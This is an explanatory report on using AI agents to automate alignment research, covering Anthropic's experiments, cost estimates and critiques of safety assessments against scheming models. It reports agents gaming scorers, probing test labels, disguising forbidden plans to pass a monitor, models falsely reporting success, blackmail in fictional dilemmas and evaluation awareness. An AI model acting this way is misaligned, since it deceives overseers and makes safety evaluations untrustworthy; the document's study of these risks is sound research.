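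In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using a student about eight times as large as its teacher. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in total, including computing, or roughly $22 an hour.

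Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings and code. They never received the correct labels, but a separate server scored the predictions they submitted. They started with the code for the published methods, so they could build on it.

One of the methods they found, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75. It works as follows.

1. The teacher labels every example.
2. The student turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar lists.
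3. A program rates each example. The rating is higher if similar examples have the same label, if a simple formula can predict the label from the numbers, if many other examples are similar, and if the teacher was fairly sure but not certain.
4. The program keeps the better half of the examples, with a balance between the two possible labels.
5. The student trains on that half.

A label that disagrees with the labels of similar examples is more likely to be wrong, so relying less on such labels exposes the student to fewer mistakes. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", though each step is easy to follow.

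### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the agents' two best ideas on mathematics and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human score. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code.

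The researchers also tried one method, which had earlier scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tested only this one idea, and they suspect they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. So far, though, the agents' success with two small models has not produced a better way to train a large one.

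People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of some examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed help made the agents perform worse. When given a fixed sequence of steps, they stopped running the small early tests they otherwise used to rule out bad ideas.

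People chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the scoring program and caught the agents cheating. So Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark seems to overstate the case in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), when he calls choosing directions "the only meaningful role a human played".

### Shortcuts in the scoring

In the April experiment, the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

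- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked. They also worked out which AI model had written each program, and which models made more mistakes.
- Agents trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.
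- Agents changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the correct label, and they used it on the five questions they were least sure of.

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but they predicted none of these tricks. When they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

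Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 is probably due to luck and adjustment to that test. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the best idea works, because the agents had not developed it on those questions.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten known kinds of misbehaviour and asked agents to train them out of small AI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they followed these steps.

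1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a more capable model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
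5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that left its score on even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

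The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results of the best method for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it has shown it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
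| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
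| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the best method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The final test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge scores the worst of it. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

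A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in these conversations. On deception, where a lower Petri score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved behaviour almost as much as the winner. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether behaviour stops improving as benchmark scores rise. If it does, much of the agents' later work raised benchmark scores without making the models safer.

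The agents' methods for fixing the ten failures all made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's claim that the agents fixed all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities is therefore too generous. The newer version of the paper says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

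### Training a model close to a finished product

Claude Sonnet 5 was also asked to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which received the full training, closed 72%.

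This is a much more relevant test than the ones on small models, because an AI company might well use one model to align a stronger successor. But the 65% is less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was improving its score on the same Petri audit that produced the final figure, and the early version had already learned from some alignment data. The usual training also has to prevent many problems besides these ten. The experiment didn't include the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a model would normally go through before release, so the improvement might not survive it.

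### Comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then ran the ideas under the same rules.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed 68%. On jailbreaks, the figures were 67% and 10%. Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias, though a method could score zero because just one benchmark didn't improve or because it failed the capability check.

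People had only one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Part of that advantage is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the typical measurement error was three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

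A fairer test would have let people revise their ideas after seeing the results. But the agents can make 150 attempts in two days, which a person can't, so the comparison is still useful for deciding how to divide the work.

Starting 30 new runs from the human ideas made no difference compared with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In another test, on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made them explore more widely at first, but the effect disappeared after about 20 methods.

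This seems to contradict the April experiment, where different starting directions helped. One possible reason is that the August agents already had a good survey of earlier human research. In a single run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents may no longer need a researcher to suggest where to start, but they still rely heavily on published research.

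The August agents also cheated, and a monitor caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to pass review. None of these attempts produced a winning method. The true number may be higher, because the monitor was also Opus 4.8 and the agents often described their cheating in their reasoning, whereas a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

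### What the agents cost

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour, so one human hour cost as much as nearly 38 agent hours. But the $4 covers only the use of Claude. The $22 an hour in the April experiment also includes computing, and at that rate the ratio is about seven.

The table compares total costs, assuming that the two authors in April worked eight hours a day at the same $150 rate and that everyone in August used the full eight hours.

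| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| April: two authors, PGR of 0.23 | 112 | $16,800, without computing |
| April: nine agents, PGR of 0.97 | 800 | $18,000, with computing |
| August: all human ideas for an average failure | 34 | $5,100, without computing |
| August: five agents, until they beat the best human idea | 32 | $128, without computing |

In April the agents cost about as much as the people but scored four times as high. Paying people for 800 hours would have cost $120,000. In August the agents worked about as many hours as the people and cost one-fortieth as much. If each agent had also used a chip the whole time, at an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the cost would have doubled to about $260, a twentieth of what the human ideas cost.

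These figures leave out most of the human work that made the experiments possible. For example, someone inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each August benchmark before accepting it, which comes to 2,500 items across roughly 50 benchmarks. At two minutes per item, the inspection would take 83 hours and cost $12,500 at the same hourly rate. Running five agents for the full 48 hours on all ten failures would cost $9,600 at $4 per agent-hour. The inspection alone may therefore have cost more than all the agents' research, even without counting the work of creating the benchmarks or inspecting the ones that were rejected.

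The time people spend checking is missing too. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions takes them far less time than coming up with those solutions would. They expect checking to become harder if agents develop methods that people can't easily follow.

Much of this work only has to be done once. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, and other teams can reuse the benchmarks until models become too good at them. The first fix for a newly discovered failure therefore takes far more work than each later attempt to improve it.

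### Results from other projects

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from an earlier Anthropic project, describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. This makes the August result less surprising but doesn't independently confirm it, since all three projects came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Gear Live (2026), the company defines this as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. The announcement was also about AI research in general, so it is little evidence of what AI can do in alignment.

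Cheap research can still lead to large bills, because researchers evidently run many more experiments when each one becomes cheaper. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth were spending over $7,000. For comparison, a person paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025.

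*Aligning Autoresearch*, published in late October 2026, studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks. It found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current agents were poor at finding where another agent had cheated. Human ideas may have added so little in the August experiment because the benchmarks already existed.

### The scores came first

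In each of these successes, people had built a way to score the work automatically before the agents started. Anthropic said it had chosen the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". Lean's proof checker gives mathematicians a similar advantage.

The score also has to measure the right thing. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Similarly, three teams working on jailbreaks each improved the score on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Some rejected methods had raised their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests as well.

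So building good benchmarks is enabling work. Many alignment tasks have no reliable score because people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues. Some failures are so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them yet, so the agents have no score to improve.

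## Which alignment work is hard to hand over to AI?

Before an AI company releases a new model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Test scores help, but that person still has to judge what they imply about untested situations. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could get this judgement catastrophically wrong, even if none of them tries to deceive anyone.

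In one plan, each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. AI agents and human researchers study the new model and then write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company releases the model, and copies of it join the team that will assess its successor. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

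The estimate has to be calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming should be scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against the weather every day, but a safety team may learn that its estimates were too low only when a model does something disastrous.

Small chances of error also add up over generations of models. If each assessment has a 2% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance that at least one of ten assessments does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The scheming model then helps assess the next one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want each assessment to also estimate whether people will be able to check the new model's research.

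### Judging what a test shows

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others don't, but people still judge the results well. For example, it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can recognise one. In a hard-to-supervise task, the criteria are unclear and people's judgement is also systematically wrong.

Many alignment tasks are hard to hand over to AI because researchers can't measure alignment directly. They can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see what happens. Instead, they test its honesty in invented situations, study weaker models or look for warning signs in its internal workings. Then they have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

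Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in a set of fictional dilemmas. In one of them, the model learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

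Training on near-copies of the test improved results on that test, but a broader audit, which the researchers had not trained for, found that it did not reduce misbehaviour in general. Training on examples in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice produced the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best on the broader audit.

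Both methods removed about 95% of the misbehaviour on the original test, so an agent that saw only that score would have had no reason to prefer the second. Someone had to suspect that the score was misleading and choose a test different enough to show it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

AI agents could run broader audits too, and a good audit that tests situations outside the training data will catch many such mistakes. But someone has to choose the situations, and no list of them is complete. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the dilemmas, yet Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't yet rule out that it would choose to do something catastrophic in some other situation.

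The advice examples show that good behaviour can carry over from one setting to a very different one, but it is hard to predict when it will. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also worries that problems will become harder to catch by reading models' written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

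Science usually survives bad judgement because later experiments correct it. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed in the aether, a substance that light waves supposedly travelled through. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, but the mistake did little harm in the meantime. If a company releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment, however, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

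### Ten tests with the same blind spot

People can also draw a badly wrong conclusion from sound evidence by combining it incorrectly. Suppose each of ten tests misses a scheming model 30% of the time, and a new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass them all with probability 0.3^10, or about 1 in 169,000. If the tests are fully correlated, so that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, the probability is 30%, the same as for a single test.

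Suppose also that researchers thought the model had a 20% chance of scheming before they tested it, and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. If *m* is the chance that a scheming model passes every test, the chance that this one is scheming after ten passes is

0.2·*m*/(0.2·*m* + 0.8).

| How the tests go wrong | *m* | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0006% | 1 in 677,000 |
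| In two independent groups of five, each fully correlated | 9% | 2.2% |
| All together | 30% | 7.0% |
| All together with a probability of 10%, otherwise independently | 3% | 0.7% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because researchers are seldom certain that their tests are independent. A team that is 90% sure should still report a 0.7% chance of scheming, about 5,000 times the figure it would get by assuming independence. A hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly lower that figure, because they would share the same flaw. One more test with a different flaw, which also missed 30% of scheming models, would lower it to about 0.2%.

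Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each conclude a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of AI behaviour. In this theory, training picks out one of the many characters that a model has learned to imitate from text. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

A model that can tell when people are testing it would create the same kind of correlation, since it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that models often notice when they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, it found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the awareness, misbehaviour rose modestly, so the tests had made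 the model look somewhat safer than it was.

Comparing the tests two at a time doesn't always reveal the problem. For example, there could be four equally common kinds of scheming model and three tests, A, B and C. One kind evades all three tests, one evades only A, one only B and one only C. Each test misses half the models. A quarter of the models evade both tests in any pair, as they would if the tests were independent. But a quarter also evade all three, whereas only an eighth would evade three independent tests.

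Engineers who argue that a complex system is safe can use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. These help with known dependencies, but new ones can appear suddenly. For instance, if a new model became able to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. An AI agent could simplify the calculation by selecting a few key studies, but people would then have to trust its selection.

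### Why people may miss an AI's mistakes

Human researchers make all these kinds of mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes could be harder to find. One reason is correlation. Copies of the same model share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots, and agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

Alignment work is also hard to hand over because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training cuts the first kind by 90% and the second by 10%, the papers contain 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second. Reviewers then catch 18 errors and miss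 82.

Judging by the errors they find, the reviewers would think the work had become more than five times as good, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by less than a fifth. Training still helps somewhat in this example, and the danger comes from the reviewers' growing confidence.

An AI may also make mistakes so unlike a person's that nobody thinks to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name the model under test can read. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Reviewers could spot the file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, which a reviewer would not know to remove.

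AI agents could also produce far more work than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words, or roughly one part in ten thousand. If computing power keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the share falls to about one part in a million after four years. This overstates the problem, because supervisors don't need to read every intermediate thought. But if they read only summaries, they depend on whatever wrote them, which will probably be another AI.

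Finally, the best argument that a very advanced AI is safe might use ideas that no person can follow. The proof checker Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, but nothing similar exists for an argument about what an AI will do in the world.

Models already produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. According to the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could catch this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible, but with an open research question they wouldn't know whether it could be solved.

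That evidence shows AI agents make such errors, but it doesn't show that people miss more of them in AI work than in human work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help settle this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

### Three kinds of alignment work

"Automating alignment" covers jobs that differ greatly in difficulty. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides them as follows:

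- Empirical research means designing and running experiments, once somebody has decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. Anthropic's automated researchers have done some of both, with benchmarks that people designed.

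Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research when he considers what AI can take over, although researchers normally treat it as part of empirical research because the same people do both. He says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. The rest of an experiment needs almost the same skills as research that makes AI more capable, which companies are already automating, but choosing what to measure produces no clear sign of success. An agent can use an honesty benchmark to test a training method, but the scores don't show whether the benchmark measures honesty.

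A mistake at this stage also spreads to later work. If one agent designs a flawed measure and a thousand others spend a month improving their scores on it, the flaw carries over to all their results.

Researchers might even become better at aligning systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Cotton-Barratt points out that they could then end up with a less aligned system by choosing the one with the best score than by following the training method they believed in most. A company would find it hard to favor the method over the score, because it would have to explain why it had released the model with the lower safety score.

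He thinks that AI able to do conceptual research well would more or less solve the alignment problem, because it could work out how to do the other two kinds of work and how far to trust the results. Direct work could also produce a perfectly safe system, but without better concepts it would be hard to be confident that the system was safe, and a method that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

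### A forecast of what AI will speed up first

In January 2026 the researcher Jan Wehner tried to forecast which areas of AI research would be the first to go ten times as fast with AI's help. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI can speed up the area more easily. He then averaged each area's scores, giving the most weight to the factors he thought mattered most.

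His figures for alignment theory, the most conceptual of the ten areas, are as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Work is engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Plenty of data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Feedback is clear | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.45 |
| Labour is scarcer than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
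| Scheming AI could do little damage | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Companies have a reason to automate it | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Total | 8.6 | | 34.76 |

The score is 34.76/8.6, or 4.04, the lowest of the ten. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the computing factor. Theorists need very little computing power, so a shortage of chips would not hold back extra workers. But that helps only if AI can do the work, and the other factors mostly suggest that it can't. Without the computing factor, the score is 9.76/6.1, or 1.6.

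The same change affects the other areas too.

| Area | All seven factors | Without computing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is hard to check) | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.03** |
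| Pretraining methods | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Later stages of training | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Making and selecting data | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Software that helps models act as agents | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Cheaper training and use of models | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.27** |

Capabilities research leads by 1.24 points with all seven factors included. Without the computing factor, it leads by 3.23 points, and every capabilities area scores higher than every safety area. So if computing power limits capabilities research less than Wehner assumed, safety research could fall much further behind.

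Wehner asked readers to take his conclusions lightly. He had spent about a week on them and was unsure of both the weights and the scores, which combined his own ratings with those of three chatbots. He left out how easily researchers can divide the work, which steps will still need people, and what happens if researchers move between fields. He also thought that better AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, which would make the order unimportant. The scores don't predict dates or speeds, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few months or several years.

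His model is most useful for showing that the difference comes from feedback, where safety research averages 3.4 and capabilities research 7.5. Lermen describes the same imbalance. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026 because developers could see at once whether a change had helped. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model would refuse to seize power.

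### Can people make automation safe enough?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at doing so. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments expose many bad ideas even when reviewers have poor judgment. He expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, but AI agents could do the empirical research first, including research on how to supervise AI and predict its behaviour. People could then use the results to automate the conceptual research more safely.

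Carlsmith's plan depends on people being able to judge the early work well enough, and on scheming AIs not sabotaging it. He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems wherever they want AI to do work that is hard to judge, so they will spend a lot on solving them. But he recognizes that this might not be enough, because mistakes in other fields may do less damage and the solutions may come too late to leave enough time for alignment.

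A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that capabilities researchers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment researchers ultimately have only fallible human judgement. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. This is a good objection to leaving the final assessment to AI, but a weaker one to automating experiments, where the results often show that a prediction was wrong.

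Researchers have also proposed ways to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. One of the best known is debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018.

1. One AI makes a claim and divides its argument into parts.
2. A second AI picks the part it thinks is wrong.
3. The first AI divides that part further, and they continue until the disputed part is small enough for a person to judge.

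If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round of debate halves the part in dispute, only one step is left after ten rounds. A person who couldn't have checked the whole argument can then decide the debate by checking that step.

Checking an argument part by part suits a mathematical proof, which fails if any step is wrong. A safety assessment can fail even if every step is right. In the example of the ten tests, it can be true that each test misses 30% of scheming models, but the assessment can still be wrong if the tests miss the same models. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving himself, say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Some of the parts will also still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Debate would help if the parts were easier to judge than the whole, but researchers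 don't yet know how often that is true in alignment.

Another approach is to train agents on a similar task with known answers and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn their flaws.

AI's success in mathematics is the best reason to think it may be capable of conceptual work. In January, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Wehner gave alignment theory only 1.5 for the insight factor. Raising that to 8 lifts the area's score, excluding computing, from 1.6 to 3.2, which is still the lowest of the ten areas. Raising the feedback score to 8 instead lifts it to 4.3, so in this model clear feedback would help more than better ideas.

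Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof of it. Alignment theorists have no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to be honest or to accept correction, and the proof checker Lean can't supply one. Progress in mathematics will therefore help most with the parts of alignment that researchers can state precisely.

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, a planner can't assume that agents that prove hard theorems will also be good at writing safety assessments.

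Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring that skill directly by giving agents the notes and code from completed projects that are too recent to be in the agents' training data, then comparing how well agents and people continue the work. They also suggest testing whether agents can predict groups of related events, which requires the same skill as combining correlated evidence. An agent that did badly on these tests would clearly not be ready to assess a new model. A good result would be weaker evidence of readiness, because the tests can include only questions that people have already answered.

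## How should alignment effort be divided between now and later?

A question is deferrable if more capable researchers, human or AI, will be able to answer it later and still in time. Such questions are hard to recognise in advance. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a February 2026 essay by Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at the AI strategy organisation Forethought, proposes that people should by default put off any question whose answer will matter only after AI has increased their capacity for strategy research a hundredfold.

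The essay's rough guess is that this will happen in about five years, though it could take from 18 months to 15 years. Until then, there are far more questions than people to study them. A year of work on a question that will later receive a hundred years of work adds only about 1% to the total, so that year usually does more good on something people need to know sooner.

### Which questions can wait

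Most fields contain both kinds of question. The table gives some of the essay's examples.

| Field | Study now | Leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether AI could seek power before it is superintelligent, and how to make early systems trustworthy | How to align a superintelligence that appears in a world much like today's |
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Laws for living alongside superintelligent agents |
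| Coups | Whether near-term AI makes them easier | How to prevent coups that only very strong AI makes possible |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear before people want to make them | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to prefer a deal to sabotage |
| AI welfare | Which early decisions will be hard to reverse | How companies should respond to each kind of claim an AI makes about itself |
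| Space | Basic concepts, and perhaps some coalition-building | How to divide up the galaxies |

The questions to study now are about early decisions, early dangers, choices that are hard to reverse, and basic concepts. Basic concepts are on this list because AI may become good at research within an existing set of ideas before it can invent a better set. If so, better concepts developed now would stay useful for longer, because AI systems doing research would use them too.

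The rule assumes fairly gradual progress. If AI jumps from today's abilities to superintelligence, there will be no period in between when people have a hundred times today's research capacity. The essay accepts that someone who expects such a jump could reasonably work on superintelligence now. It also recommends a quick first answer to most deferrable questions, in case they can't wait after all.

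The rule also works better for thinking than for building. AI may be able to design a network for detecting new diseases in an afternoon, but people will still need months or years to manufacture and install it.

### How much work a deferrable question still deserves

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that nobody can be certain the AI help will come. Let *p* be the probability that AI does an overwhelming amount of work on a topic before people need the answer. Work done today is worth almost nothing if that happens and keeps its full value otherwise, so on average it keeps about 1 − *p* of its value.

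For a topic with *p* = 0.5, that means losing half. This often won't change what someone should do, because the best project in one field can easily be more than twice as good as the best project in another. Ord therefore thinks the prospect of AI help should influence people's choices but shouldn't rule topics out.

He also worked out what this means for a whole field. Suppose the returns to research are logarithmic, so that *x* years of work on a topic of importance *w* are worth *w*·ln *x*. One more year then adds *w*/*x*, or *w*·(1 − *p*)/*x* after allowing for AI help. The best split makes this figure equal for every topic, since otherwise the field could gain by moving a year of work from one topic to another. The total work on each topic should therefore be proportional to

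*w*·(1 − *p*).

Here is the result for three topics, first when they are equally important and then when the last is five times as important as the others.

| *p* | Weight if equally important | Share of work | Weight if the last is five times as important | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62.5% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.25% | 0.5 | 25% |

A topic that AI will very probably take over can still deserve a quarter of the work if it is important enough. A quarter is much more work than the quick first answer the essay recommends.

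The shares include work that people have already done. In the equal case, 160 years of work would be split into 100, 50 and 10 years across the three topics. If people have already spent 30 years on the last topic, they should stop working on it for now and divide new work between the other two.

Ord pointed out that he had considered only two extremes, overwhelming AI help and none. It is easy to include a middle case. If AI does *k* times as much work on a topic as people have done, an extra year of human work keeps 1/(1 + *k*) of its value, so on average it keeps

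1 − *p* + *p*/(1 + *k*).

With *p* = 0.9 and a hundred times as much AI work as human work, this is about 11%, close to Ord's answer. It rises to 19% if AI does only nine times as much work as people, and to 55% if AI only matches what people have done. Someone who expects useful but limited AI help should postpone much less.

### Planning for the worlds without AI help

One of the essay's authors agreed with Ord's mathematics but thought that discounting a topic by 1 − *p* could mislead people about what to do. Work on a deferrable question matters mainly in worlds where the AI help doesn't come, so a researcher should ask what would be useful in those worlds and how much influence people would have there.

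For example, a plan for aligning superintelligence that needs 10,000 AI researchers would be useless in the scenarios that justified writing it early. A simpler plan that a few dozen people could carry out might be worth having.

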